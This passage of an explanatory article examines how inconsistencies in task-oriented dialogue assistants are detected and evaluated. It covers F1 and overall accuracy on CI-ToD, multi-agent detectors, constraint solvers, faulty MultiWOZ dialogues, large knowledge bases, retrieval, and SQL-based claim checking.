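wrong labels = 2 × errors caught × (1/F1 − 1)

GPT-4o's F1 scores imply at most 170 wrong labels in the test set (30 for QI, 75 for HI and 65 for KBI), even if it caught every error. It got at least one of the three labels wrong on about 132 replies, so at least 94 of those replies must have had just one wrong label.

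The formula also shows the other way the two measures can diverge. At a given F1, a detector that catches more errors also gets more labels wrong, because its extra false alarms outnumber the extra errors it catches. The semantic-graph classifier caught 40 of the 64 HI cases with 22 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.635 and 46 wrong labels. A detector that caught 60 of them with 60 false alarms would have a higher F1, 0.652, but 64 wrong labels. Each extra wrong label can make a reply count as wrong even when its other labels are all correct.

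F1 scores and overall accuracy have moved in opposite directions. With Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, MAC-CIToD's full connection had higher F1 scores on all three labels than S3 Agent, an earlier method that combines several perspectives, but its overall accuracy was lower (47.4% against 52.2%). When the researchers reversed the order of CGIM's cycle, all three F1 scores rose (HI went from 0.567 to 0.599), but the model got one fewer reply entirely right.

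An engineer who wants to know why a reply is wrong may prefer overall accuracy, because the explanation is correct only if all the labels are correct. An engineer who cares about one type of error, such as false statements about prices, would learn more from the F1 for KBI.

### When an agent gets its own label back

Giving the HI agent more labels didn't always help. With GPT-4o, the agent had an F1 of 0.537 on its own and 0.629 with the other two agents' labels. When it also received its own label from the first round, its F1 dropped to 0.550. The researchers conclude that redundant information can mislead the model.

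If models tend to repeat an answer they have already given, that would explain GPT-3.5's result but not those of Llama 3.1 or GLM-4. GPT-3.5's F1 with all three labels was 0.545, the same as in the first round. Llama 3.1 kept most of its improvement, and GLM-4, a small Chinese model, ended up below its first-round score.

The paper also states that the HI agent consistently does best when it receives only the other two labels. This holds for the four models in its comparison but not for Gemma 2, which the comparison leaves out. In the paper's main results, Gemma 2's F1 for HI was 0.624 when the agent also received its own label and 0.468 when it did not.

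Chance may account for some of these differences. The QI agent receives the same information, the KBI label, in the cycle and central connections, so its F1 should be the same in both unless the prompts differ in some other way. The two scores are less than one percentage point apart for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2, but 2.6 points apart for Llama 3.1 and 4.0 for GLM-4. The models' output is partly random, and the researchers set the randomness higher for the open models. Small differences between connection types are therefore weak evidence, especially for HI, which has few cases.

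The choice of central agent involves a trade-off too. In a test with GPT-3.5, each agent did best when it was at the centre. Putting the KBI agent there instead of the HI agent raised the F1 for KBI by about 20 points and lowered the F1 for HI by about 10. A company that worries mainly about false prices or opening hours might do better with the KBI agent at the centre.

### Reasoning models

The five models in the MAC-CIToD comparison all date from 2024 or earlier. Unlike reasoning models, GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, does not work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The researchers also limited each answer, including the reasons, to 512 tokens. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would achieve.

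A test outside dialogue suggests that the difference could be large. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of contradictory relations between places on an imaginary map, such as A east of B, B east of C, and C east of A. The prompt asked for the position of one place relative to another, or for the word "inconsistent" if the relations could not all be true. A model has to combine several relations to find the contradiction, because no single relation is wrong on its own.

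| Model | Contradictions recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 58.4% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 91.3% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 98.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, so the reasoning training probably explains much of the 20-point gap between them. But reasoning alone doesn't guarantee a good detector, because R1 still missed two in five contradictions.

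All 380 samples contained a contradiction, so the test could not reveal false alarms, and a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. Other results from Lin and colleagues make it less likely that o4-mini did this. On a consistent map with the same kind of relations, it got at most about 3% of comparisons wrong in either direction, east–west or north–south. GPT-4o got more than 70% wrong, so it evidently could not combine the relations.

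The samples may also be less varied than one would expect from their number. The imaginary map had 20 places, which gives exactly 380 ordered pairs. If the researchers asked about every pair on one contradictory map, a model that noticed the contradiction in one question would probably notice it in most of the others.

This skill matters for assistants because a detector has to combine several rows to check the claim that there are three Spanish restaurants, much as the models had to combine several relations. But the map problems state every relation and name every place. In a conversation, a detector must also work out which hotel a driver means by "what is the address", which the map problems don't test.

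## Can a constraint solver do the checking?

An ordinary program won't miscount the Spanish restaurants in a table, as a language model may, but it needs the assistant's reply in a form it can check. Labruna and colleagues provide this by treating a dialogue as a constraint satisfaction problem, which has variables, possible values for each, and rules about which combinations may occur. In a sudoku, for example, the empty cells are the variables, the digits 1 to 9 are the values, and the rules forbid repeating a digit in any row, column or box. A constraint solver is a program that searches for combinations that satisfy every rule. *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction* (Labruna and Magnini, 2024) introduced the approach with the same six rules and a smaller set of restaurant dialogues.

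### Variables and rules

The variables are the words in a dialogue that mention an attribute from the knowledge base, such as "Spanish" or "cheap", or a number of matching entries, such as "three". They come from the user's turns as well as the assistant's. Six rule patterns restrict the values they can take:

| Rule | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | A value must be of the right type | "A restaurant in the ___" takes an area, not a price |
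| C2 | Linked mentions must have the same value | The user asks for Italian food, and the reply is about Italian food |
| C3 | Values of one type within a turn must differ | "We have ___, ___ or ___ restaurants" |
| C4 | No record may match | "There are no restaurants serving ___ food" |
| C5 | At least one record must match | "We have many ___ restaurants in the ___" |
| C6 | Exactly the stated number of records must match | "There are ___ restaurants in the ___" |

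C1 concerns language, C2 and C3 concern the conversation, and C4 to C6 compare the conversation with the knowledge base. A reply that breaks C4, C5 or C6 therefore has a KBI. A reply that breaks C2 may have a QI or an HI, and the solver doesn't distinguish between them.

The solver lists every assignment of values that satisfies the rules. If the dialogue's words match one of these assignments, the dialogue counts as consistent. If they match none, the solver finds the assignment that differs from the dialogue in the fewest places, and those differences are the suggested repair. An engineer learns which word is wrong and what could replace it, whereas the classifiers tested on CI-ToD give only a label.

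### Three Spanish restaurants

The dialogue about Spanish restaurants shows the method at work. The knowledge base has three records:

| Name | Area | Food | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taberna | centre | Spanish | cheap |
| Espana | centre | Spanish | moderate |
| Beirut | centre | Lebanese | cheap |

The four turns contain eleven variables:

| Turn | Variables |
|---|---|
| User asks for Spanish food | x₁ = Spanish |
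| Assistant describes the options | x₂ = three, x₃ = Spanish, x₄ = cheap, x₅ = moderate |
| User asks for somewhere cheap and Spanish in any area | x₆ = cheap, x₇ = any, x₈ = Spanish |
| Assistant recommends a restaurant | x₉ = Beirut, x₁₀ = cheap, x₁₁ = Lebanese |

The assistant's first reply breaks C6, which requires x₂ to equal the number of records with Spanish food. That number is two, so the repair is to change "three" to "two".

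According to Labruna and colleagues, the second reply breaks C2 because "Lebanese" should match "Spanish" in the earlier turns. Changing only that word would create a new error, since Beirut doesn't serve Spanish food. C5 requires at least one record that fits the whole description, and the only cheap Spanish restaurant is Taberna. The name therefore has to change too, which brings the total for the dialogue to three changes.

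The C2 verdict is less clear than it looks because the written definition of C2 only links mentions that share both an attribute and a value, such as food = Spanish. "Lebanese" is a different value, so C2 does not link it to "Spanish". Linking all mentions of food would catch the error, but it would also penalise an assistant that correctly offers Lebanese food after finding nothing Spanish. In an experiment, researchers can start from a correct dialogue and use its original values to decide which mentions belong together, but a live reply has no correct original to compare against.

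C2 and C3 can also clash. Suppose an assistant replies that Taberna is cheap and that Beirut is cheap too. Read literally, C2 requires the two prices to match and C3 requires them to differ. No assignment satisfies both rules, so the solver would reject a true reply.

The smallest repair isn't always the right one either. In a shorter dialogue, the user might ask for Spanish food and the assistant might answer that Beirut serves Lebanese food. Correcting the assistant's reply takes two changes, to the name and the food, but changing the user's "Spanish" to "Lebanese" takes only one, and none of the six rules forbids it. The solver would correctly flag the dialogue but change the user's request instead of the assistant's reply. An engineer could prevent this by holding the user's words fixed.

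### The test on 108 dialogues

Labruna and colleagues tested the solver's accuracy on 108 dialogues from MultiWOZ, each paired with a small knowledge base of relevant records. Half of the dialogues were consistent. In the other half, the researchers had randomly changed attribute values so that the dialogue contradicted its knowledge base. The solver gave one verdict per dialogue, so guessing would be right half the time.

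| Source of the variables | Accuracy | Correct verdicts out of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotations, whole dialogue | 91.6% | 99 |
| Human annotations, turn by turn | 79.0% | about 85 |
| GPT-4o, whole dialogue | 75.9% | 82 |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 54 |

In the turn-by-turn version, the solver checked each turn separately and rejected the dialogue if any turn failed. Accuracy was lower, as one would expect, because some errors, such as the offer of a Lebanese restaurant, can't be detected from a single turn. Checking turns separately also gives the solver more chances to raise a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 3% per turn, for example, it would reject about a quarter of consistent nine-turn dialogues.

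Only the GPT-4o version could run on new conversations, because nobody annotates those by hand. With 108 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval for its score is roughly 68% to 84%, which is clearly better than chance. Its three-dialogue gap with the turn-by-turn version is too small to be meaningful, but its 17-dialogue gap with the best version is large enough. Labruna and colleagues attribute the GPT-4o version's errors mainly to imperfect extraction of the variables.

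One possible reason is that neither prompt included an instruction to extract restaurant names or counts. GPT-4o received the two prompts in sequence, the first to extract attributes and the second to correct the result. Both refer to a "user utterance", and the second limits the attributes to area, food and price. Unless another step supplied the names and counts, the automated version could not have detected the false "three" or replaced Beirut with Taberna.

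The GPT-4o version made 26 mistakes, which the paper doesn't divide into misses and false alarms. The solver could have rejected nearly half of the consistent dialogues, if all 26 were false alarms, or accepted nearly half of the inconsistent ones, if all 26 were misses. A company would need to know roughly how the mistakes divide before letting the solver block replies.

The test was also easier for the solver than real use would be. Beforehand, the researchers removed about 10% of the source dialogues, which they had judged faulty using manual inspection and the solver itself. They may have discarded some consistent dialogues that the solver wrongly rejected, or kept some faulty ones that it wrongly accepted. Either mistake would have raised the solver's score.

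The researchers also planted the errors specifically to break the rules about the knowledge base, so a solver built on those rules ought to find them. Its score is weak evidence of how well it would find other kinds of errors, such as a reply that promises a terrace no record mentions.

The biggest gap in the evaluation is that it compares three versions of the solver with random guessing, but not with a language model that judges each dialogue directly. GPT-4o was already reading the dialogues to extract variables, so the researchers could also have asked it whether each one agreed with the records. Without that result, we can't tell whether the solver improves on GPT-4o alone. The CI-ToD scores can't replace it because they measure three labels per reply instead of one verdict per dialogue.

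### Faulty dialogues in MultiWOZ

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski et al., 2018), a standard collection of dialogues, contains many faulty ones even though people wrote them. Its 10,438 conversations come from 1,249 crowd workers, who played a tourist and a clerk at an information centre. The clerk entered the tourist's requirements in a web form, which searched a database of hotels, restaurants, trains and so on. Several workers could contribute to the same conversation, but Budzianowski and colleagues found only a small share of the dialogues incoherent.

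Labruna and colleagues removed a different kind of fault. They blame annotation errors, or mistakes in the labels attached to the text, so the conversation itself may have been fine. They worked with the corrected edition introduced in *MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020). That paper attributes the inconsistent labels to annotators interpreting the same material differently, and its examples include labels that omit information plainly present in the text. A solver that relies on such labels can reject a correct dialogue.

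Other researchers have found faults at similar or higher rates. *Using Textual Interface to Align External Knowledge for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) describes an attempt to replay all 10,438 conversations against the database. In 2,373 of them (23%), a reply mentioned something the researchers could not trace to the preceding context, including the search results. They then checked 250 dialogues by hand. They judged 74% of those about a single subject, such as hotels, consistent, compared with 43% of those covering several subjects.

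The paper doesn't say whether the 250 came from the whole collection or only from the 2,373 suspect dialogues. If they came from the suspect ones, and these had the collection's usual mix of subjects, about 47% of the suspect dialogues were inconsistent. That would be about 11% of the whole collection, close to the 10% that Labruna and colleagues found. If the 250 came from the whole collection, nearly half of MultiWOZ would be inconsistent by this standard.

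Other datasets have this problem too. Chen and Yu (2022), in *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them*, had five experts review samples from ten datasets, including MultiWOZ and KVRET, the source of CI-ToD. They concluded that about 10% of the dialogues in such a dataset typically contain some noise. Noise is a broader category than inconsistency, since it includes awkward phrasing and dates in mixed formats.

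Removing faulty dialogues was therefore reasonable in principle. If 10% of the supposedly consistent half of a test set is faulty, a perfect detector would score only 95%, because it would flag errors that the answer key doesn't contain. Using human reviewers without the solver would have avoided the bias.

### Filling in the blanks

Labruna and colleagues also used the solver to test language models. They replaced the attribute values in 950 MultiWOZ dialogues with blanks and asked each model to fill them in from a knowledge base. The solver counted a completed dialogue as fully consistent only if it satisfied every rule. As a second measure, the solver found the valid assignment closest to the model's and counted how many blanks agreed.

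| Method | Dialogues fully consistent | Blanks that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Random value of the right type | 1% | 12% |
| Most frequent value of the right type | 6% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 41% |
| o1 | 14% | 42% |

The GPT-4o row comes from a test in which the model filled in missing words in fixed sentences, so it doesn't show that 86% of the model's conversations with customers go wrong. The researchers blanked out the user's words as well as the assistant's, so the model had to guess what the user wanted. A live assistant is told what the user wants and can choose its own sentences.

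In a sample dialogue from Labruna and Magnini, the user asks for a certain kind of food, and the assistant replies that there are no restaurants of some kind, with both kinds left blank. To satisfy C4, the second blank needs a value that no record contains. But in the larger experiment, the models were prompted to fill each blank with a value from the knowledge base, so a model that follows the prompt breaks the rule here. A live assistant that had a matching restaurant would not say there were none.

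In the 2024 experiment, 56 of the 131 dialogues had no valid answer, partly because the researchers had paired them with small, partly random knowledge bases. GPT-3.5 scored zero on all 56, so its overall score was 15%, compared with about 26% on the 75 dialogues that had a solution. The larger experiment may have the same problem, because its breakdown by number of solutions covers only 744 of the 950 dialogues. If the other 206 had no solution and GPT-4o scored zero on them, it got about 18% of the solvable ones right.

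The scoring is also strict, since the average dialogue has almost ten blanks and one bad choice fails the whole dialogue. The reasoning model o1 did no better than GPT-4o here, although the smaller o1-mini far outperformed GPT-4o at finding contradictions on Lin and colleagues' imaginary map. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from how the task was set up, which better reasoning could not overcome.

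The researchers dropped the rules one at a time to find out which caused the most trouble. Dropping C6, the exact-count rule, raised the share of consistent dialogues from 15% to 21%, and dropping any other single rule made no difference. Counting was therefore the main obstacle. However, these figures are almost identical to those in the 2024 study, which used a different and much smaller set of dialogues, and the paper doesn't name the model that produced its figures. The results therefore add little independent support to the earlier finding.

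The figure of up to 59% that Labruna and colleagues cite comes from a different experiment. *Are you a Good Assistant?* (2024), a study by the same three researchers and Sofia Brenna, asked open-source models to generate dialogues from a given knowledge base, so the models could write their own sentences, as a live assistant does, instead of completing someone else's. But 59% was the worst result, and if each dialogue had five assistant replies and errors were independent, an error rate of 16% per reply would be enough to produce it. The study is also from 2024, so it doesn't measure the error rate of current assistants.

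### When users change their minds

People often revise a request, but MultiWOZ offers few chances to try the solver on such revisions. Budzianowski and colleagues wrote some changes into the instructions, such as telling one tourist to ask for Australasian food and switch to British if there was none. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Oh My Mistake!* that nobody in the dataset spontaneously reverses an earlier choice. *CoPrUS* (2024) also notes that MultiWOZ speakers almost never misunderstand each other.

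Kim and colleagues extended MultiWOZ dialogues with turns in which users change their earlier requests. In one, a user books a taxi to a restaurant for after 11:45, then changes the time to 15:00 and the destination to a bed and breakfast. A state tracker registered the new destination but not the new time. Trackers did better after training on similar changes, so the researchers attribute the errors more to the data than to the models.

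The solver's main difficulty is with C2. Suppose the assistant ignores the user's change to 15:00 and confirms the taxi for 11:45. If C2 links only mentions with the same value, this reply passes because it matches the user's first request. If C2 links all mentions of the departure time, the reply fails, but so does a correct confirmation of 15:00, because the user's two requests conflict with each other. Neither version accounts for the order of the requests.

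*StateWise* (2026) describes a way to record that order. Each user turn can add, amend or revoke a requirement. The system keeps a list of active requirements, with at most one of each kind, and a separate list of those the user has withdrawn or replaced. The paper's requirements include answer formats such as bullet points, but the scheme would also suit a taxi booking. The active list would contain 15:00 and the other list 11:45, so a detector could flag a reply that confirms the old time. The detector would still need a way to interpret the user's words, since "What about 15:00?" might be a change of plan or only a question.

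### Claims the rules can't express

Many ordinary statements don't fit any of the six patterns, C1 to C6. "Taberna is the cheapest restaurant in the centre" compares several prices, and the total cost of a five-night hotel stay requires multiplication. A constraint solver could still check such statements, because MiniZinc, the language the researchers used for their rules, can handle comparisons and arithmetic. But someone would have to write the new rules, and the extraction step would have to supply the right variables. Labruna and colleagues acknowledge that extraction may need adapting for each new domain.

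Checking other statements requires information that the records don't contain. "Your table is booked" is true only if the booking went through, which a list of restaurants doesn't show. If the user asks for a phone number and the assistant gives the correct address, every value in the reply may agree with the records even though the reply doesn't answer the question. None of the six rules covers that kind of QI.

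Free text is even harder to check. A reply might describe a restaurant as "good for a quiet evening", and no attribute in the table can confirm that. For AI-generated reports, *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) proposes using symbolic rules to check whatever a program can verify definitively, and methods that combine rules with language models to check the remaining text. An assistant's replies could be split in the same way, with a solver checking counts and prices and a language model judging the rest.

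Even for counts and prices, the solver's answer is reliable only if the variables it receives are correct. If a user writes "anything but Spanish" and the extraction step records food = Spanish, the solver will accept a recommendation of Taberna and reject one of Beirut.

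## Why do large knowledge bases cause errors?

Qin and colleagues named long knowledge bases as one of three sources of error for BART, the best of their original classifiers. In their example, BART wrongly reported a KBI in a reply that agreed with a 49-row knowledge base. Most of the tables behind CI-ToD have six or seven rows. The 49 rows may be a weekly forecast for seven places, with a separate row for each place and day.

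Qin and colleagues attribute the errors to irrelevant records, which act as noise, and to the loss of structure when a program converts the table to text. A simpler possibility is that BART never received the whole table.

### Rows that don't fit

BART's input limit was 512 tokens. If the table had five columns, and each column name and value together took about six tokens, its length would be:

49 rows × 5 columns × 6 tokens = 1,470 tokens

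At 30 tokens a row, a 49-row table needs about 1,470 tokens, which is nearly three times the limit even without the conversation. Only 17 of the rows would fit. A seven-row table needs about 210 tokens and fits easily.

A missing row could easily cause a false alarm. If the reply gives Thursday's forecast for a city and the program has cut the row containing it, nothing in the input supports the reply. Because the knowledge base comes first in the input, a program that cut everything after token 512 would also remove the conversation and the reply, and the classifier's answer would be a guess. Qin and colleagues give the 512-token limit but don't say what their program cut.

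A knowledge base can grow too large for an assistant's maximum input length. *Q-TOD* (2022) describes a test in which the knowledge base grew from 8 entries to 1,024. One system's entity F1, which compares the names and values in its replies with those in reference replies, fell sharply above 64 entries because of this limit. The score stayed stable for the Q-TOD system, which writes a short search query and retrieves matching records before replying.

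### Rows that don't matter

Length limits can't fully explain the errors on CI-ToD. Longformer could read 3,000 tokens, twice as many as the 49-row table needs, but its F1 for KBI was 0.710, compared with 0.740 for BERT. That gap means little, since it amounts to about ten wrong labels out of 318 if misses and false alarms were equally common. RoBERTa is a fairer comparison because Longformer is based on it. RoBERTa scored 0.715 with about a sixth of the input length, so the longer input made almost no difference. Perhaps few of the test tables were too long for the other models, or perhaps the additional rows hurt Longformer's predictions as much as they helped.

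Research on answering questions from tables gives clearer evidence that irrelevant rows cause errors. *NeedleInATable* (2025) tested whether models could find a single cell, which requires no counting or arithmetic, and accuracy still fell as tables grew. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did best and found cells accurately in tables of 32 rows and 32 columns.

Wang, Gan and Qi (2026), in *TableRoute*, compared several ways of answering such questions. A model could read the whole table, read a smaller table containing only what seemed relevant, or write a program to extract the answer. Their own system chose among the three for each question. The scores are averages over three models from 2024:

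| Method | Mostly short tables | Mostly long tables | Mostly tables too big to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole table | 75.2% | 41.0% | not possible |
| Read a reduced table | 73.8% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Run a program | 64.6% | 59.5% | 70.4% |
| Choose a method for each question | 78.8% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

The three columns come from different sets of questions, so comparisons between them are rough. But for long tables, reducing the table raised accuracy by 20 points on the same questions. Reading the whole table was the best single method for short tables and by far the worst for long ones.

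Wang and colleagues also classified 200 wrong answers at each table size. Failing to find the relevant cells caused 17% of the errors on short tables and 26% on long ones. But the most common errors at every size were semantic mismatches, such as using the wrong column or value, and removing irrelevant rows doesn't fix those.

### Values that lose their place

In a table, a value's position shows which record it belongs to. CI-ToD's classifiers receive the table as text, where "road_block_nearby" stands between Valero, the place it describes, and Willows Market. A classifier that attaches it to the wrong place will find a conflict where there is none. A table with 49 rows has many more neighbouring values to confuse.

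Qin and colleagues call this an open challenge, but they didn't measure its effect separately. *NeedleInATable* offers some indirect evidence. Models that received a picture of the table, with its rows and columns intact, were better at finding cells. But they also got worse as tables grew, so keeping the layout is only a partial solution.

### One row or every row

How much of the knowledge base a detector needs depends on the claim it is checking. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2019) observed in *Entity-Consistent End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialogue System with KB Retriever* that a single row can usually support an assistant's reply, and designed an assistant that retrieves that row first. One row is enough to check "Taberna is cheap", but not to check a count, such as the three Spanish restaurants in the example from Labruna and colleagues.

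Confirming a claim and refuting it can also require different amounts of evidence:

| Claim | Needed to confirm it | Needed to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Taberna is cheap | Taberna's row | Taberna's row |
| There is a Lebanese restaurant | One matching row | Every row |
| There are no Italian restaurants | Every row | One matching row |
| There are two Spanish restaurants | Every row | Three matching rows, or every row if there are fewer than two matches |

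A detector that receives only part of the table will therefore make predictable mistakes. It may accept a false claim that there are no Italian restaurants, because the only Italian restaurant is in the missing part. It may also reject a true claim that there is a Lebanese restaurant.

*TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a separate project despite the similar name, illustrates the difference with a table of 48,213 car listings. Finding the price of listing 31907 requires one row, while calculating the average price of Toyotas made after 2015 requires 1,284, far more than fit in 2,000 tokens. Even if every row that fits is relevant, the average of those rows may differ from the true average.

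The researchers compared two ways of preparing evidence for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One mainly supplied retrieved rows, and the other favoured statistics that a program computed from the whole table. Retrieved rows did better on a test of lookups (79.8% against 64.0%), while statistics did better on questions from BIRD, a collection of realistic databases (35.5% against 24.7%).

Even a model that has every relevant row may miscount them. In another test, Bolourani and colleagues gave models all the rows they needed to answer 45 questions, 41 of which asked for a count. Qwen2.5-7B got 40.0% right, and 80.0% when the prompt also included computed statistics. The statistics often stated the answer, so the improvement mainly shows how badly the model counted. The newer Qwen3.5-9B got 86.7% right from the rows alone, so counting is a much smaller problem for newer models, at least when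 they are given the right rows.

### Retrieving rows before judging

One remedy is to search for relevant rows first and check the reply only against those. The detector splits the reply into separate claims, such as "Taberna is cheap" and "Taberna is in the centre". For each claim, a search program ranks the rows by shared words or similarity of meaning. The detector passes the top few rows to a classifier or language model, which checks the claim against them.

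This shortens the input and removes most of the noise, but the verdict now depends on the search. Suppose the search finds each relevant row 95% of the time, independently of the others. A claim about one row then gets its evidence 95% of the time. For a claim that there are ten matching restaurants, the chance of finding all ten is only 60%:

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

For twenty restaurants, it is 36%.

Retrieval has helped assistants cope with larger knowledge bases. Researchers usually test assistants with a small knowledge base for each conversation. According to *Multi-Grained Knowledge Retrieval for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog* (2023), existing systems performed much worse when they had to use one large knowledge base built from all the conversations. *Dual-Feedback Knowledge Retrieval for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) reports that such a change lowered entity F1 on MultiWOZ by 7.79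 points for DF-Net, but by only 3.48 for Q-TOD.

A more recent test, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), uses documents instead of rows. The assistant works for a bank whose policies and products fill 698 documents, or about 195,000 tokens. The 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents each. GPT-5.2, one of the strongest models at the time, completed about 12% of tasks with all the documents in its prompt, 25.5% when it could search them itself, and 32.7% when the researchers gave it only the documents it needed.

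The collection fitted in GPT-5.2's context window, so truncation can't explain the 20-point gap between the first and last of these scores. Searching the collection closed more than half of that gap. But even when given exactly the right documents, GPT-5.2 failed two-thirds of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in that condition, failed 60%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in applying the bank's policies. These scores measure completed tasks, not false statements, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

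In one common failure, a user asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and the assistant considers only credit cards, although other accounts have referral bonuses too. Checking that a bonus is the highest requires comparing it with those of all other accounts. A detector that also searched only the credit-card documents would find the reply well supported.

### Turning the claim into a query

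The other main remedy is to let the database do the checking. A language model receives the claim and the table's column names, and translates the claim into SQL, a standard language for querying databases. For "There are two Spanish restaurants", the query is:

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM restaurants WHERE food = 'Spanish'

The database counts the matching rows and returns 2, and the detector compares this with the claim. The count is exact regardless of the table's size. *Evergreen* (2026) extends the idea to rankings. For example, to check a claim that the centre has the most restaurants, a query can group the restaurants by area, count each group and rank the counts.

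The translation is the step most prone to error. The table below shows how a missed row or a wrong query changes the verdict on two replies about Taberna, Espana and Beirut. Two of the restaurants are Spanish, so the first reply is true and the second is false.

| Mistake | Count | "There are two Spanish restaurants" | "There is one Spanish restaurant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Accept | Reject |
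| Search misses Espana | 1 | Reject | Accept |
| Query also requires price = cheap | 1 | Reject | Accept |
| Query looks for "Spain" | 0 | Reject | Reject |

The query for "Spain" rejects the false reply only by accident. It would also accept the false claim that there are no Spanish restaurants. The database reports no error because zero is a valid count.

Empty results are a problem for assistants too. Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan (2026), in *When the Database Fails*, found that assistants often invent venues or bookings when a lookup fails, returns nothing or returns the wrong kind of record. A prompt that took account of the lookup's status cut the hallucination rate on MultiWOZ from 30.5% to 15.3%. A detector should run its own query, since reusing the assistant's results would repeat any mistake in the lookup.

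*Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) gives a real example of a wrong query. News reports stated that violent crime in downtown Seattle had fallen by 36% from one summer to the next. Thucy, a system of language models that write and run SQL, checked this against about 1.5 million police records and labelled it inaccurate. Its query had selected downtown by neighbourhood name, but about half the entries in that column were blank. The original statistic referred to a police district called sector M. When the researchers specified that district, Thucy found that incidents had fallen from 105 to 67, or 36%, and confirmed the claim.

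The researchers could find the mistake because Thucy shows its queries. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) proposes an automatic check in which a model translates the same request into SQL twice and a proof program tests whether the two queries would give the same answer on every possible database. If the answers could differ, at least one query is wrong. But the queries will pass if both define downtown in the same wrong way.

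Query-based checking can also work with documents if a model first turns them into a database. Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*. The model also made an initial judgement of each response, then reconsidered it using the query results. The average F1 across three kinds of text was 71.3%, compared with 61.6% when the model judged responses directly.

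The gain came from fewer false alarms. Precision rose from 48.2% to 61.7%, while recall fell from 95.4% to 88.9%. A version that stored the facts as simple attribute-value pairs had an F1 of 64.9%, which suggests that the structure of a database helps. However, the conversion can lose information. Vukovic and colleagues manually checked 150 documents and found that 85% of the databases captured everything in the source. A correct query to one of the other 15% could still miss a fact.

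### Tests on very large tables

Most tests of claim checking use small tables. Thucy reached 94.3% accuracy on TabFact, a standard set of claims about Wikipedia tables. Scores on much larger data are far lower, although those tests also use different claims and models.

*Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (Devasier, Putta and colleagues, 2026) uses 434 tables of international statistics, averaging about 597,000 rows each. Its fact-checking system combines the two remedies. It splits a claim into parts, retrieves the most similar table for each part, writes an SQL query and uses the result to judge the claim. The system was 36.0% accurate when the researchers supplied the right table and 15.5% accurate when it had to find the table itself.

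Guessing "true" or "false" at random would score 50%. The system did worse because it could also answer "not enough information", which was always wrong in this test and made up 53% of its verdicts. Devasier and colleagues identify retrieval as the main bottleneck. Their system found the right table for 75% of the parts it judged true, but for only 37% of those it judged false. As with the query for "Spain", the wrong evidence can still lead to a correct rejection.

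*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with databases that average 11 tables and 4.6 million records. It leaves out simple lookups and keeps claims that require sorting, totals or combining several tables. Models had to label each claim "entailed", "contradicted" or "not enough information", and more than half of the 30 tested scored below 55%. "Not enough information" is correct for 45% of the full collection, so a model that always chose it would score 45% if the test claims have the same mix. The models were also poor at recognising when the database couldn't settle a claim.

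These results don't prove that the number of rows makes the task hard. Bolourani and colleagues' system, using Qwen3.5-9B, answered 61.1% of questions correctly on tables with more than 100,000 rows, compared with 47.3% across all the long tables in the same test. The questions about the largest tables may have been easier. But once a program does the counting, finding the right table, column and filter seems to matter more than the number of rows.

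### Duplicate names and outdated records

A detector can check "Taberna is cheap" against a single row if the knowledge base lists only one Taberna. Suppose the chain opens a second, expensive branch in the north. If the assistant recommends that branch and calls it cheap, a detector that searches by name may find the cheap branch in the centre and accept the reply. It may just as easily find the northern branch and reject a correct reply about the one in the centre.

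Name clashes become more likely as a knowledge base grows. Seven rows form 21 pairs that could share a name, while 49 rows form 1,176. The usual solution is to give each record a unique identifier, which the assistant passes to the detector along with its reply. Identifiers also help with counting, because counting rows counts a branch twice if the database lists it twice, while counting distinct names merges separate branches that share a name.

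Outdated records can mislead a detector even when its search and query are correct. If a restaurant has raised its prices and the database has both the old and new records, a detector may find support for either price. The search index can also be out of date, because systems such as TableRouter build it once and reuse it for many questions. If the index isn't updated with the table, the assistant may give the new price and the detector may reject it because the index still has the old one.

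A reply that was correct last year may contradict today's records, so a developer who checks an old conversation against the current database will mistakenly label the reply a KBI. *DKAF* (2023) addresses such disagreements between dialogues and knowledge bases in assistants' training data. For a detector, the safest approach is to save the records as they stood when the assistant replied.

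## Why do long conversations cause errors?

Qin and colleagues traced BART's other errors on CI-ToD to long dialogue histories and to references that only make sense in context. In their example of a long history, the assistant tells a driver that a clinic, the Palo Alto Medical Foundation, is 2 miles away, then says in the third and last round that it is 3 miles away. The last reply is therefore an HI, but BART missed it.

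Qin and colleagues attribute the mistake to the irrelevant turns in between, but a single example can't show that. Three rounds are only about six utterances, which probably take up less of the input than the knowledge base does. To test the explanation, the researchers would have to remove the middle round and see whether BART then found the contradiction.

The knowledge base could help identify which reply is wrong. If the clinic's row lists 2 miles, the last reply is also a KBI, and a detector could flag it without reading the history. If the row lists 3 miles, the last reply is correct and the earlier one was wrong.

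### "Can I have the address"

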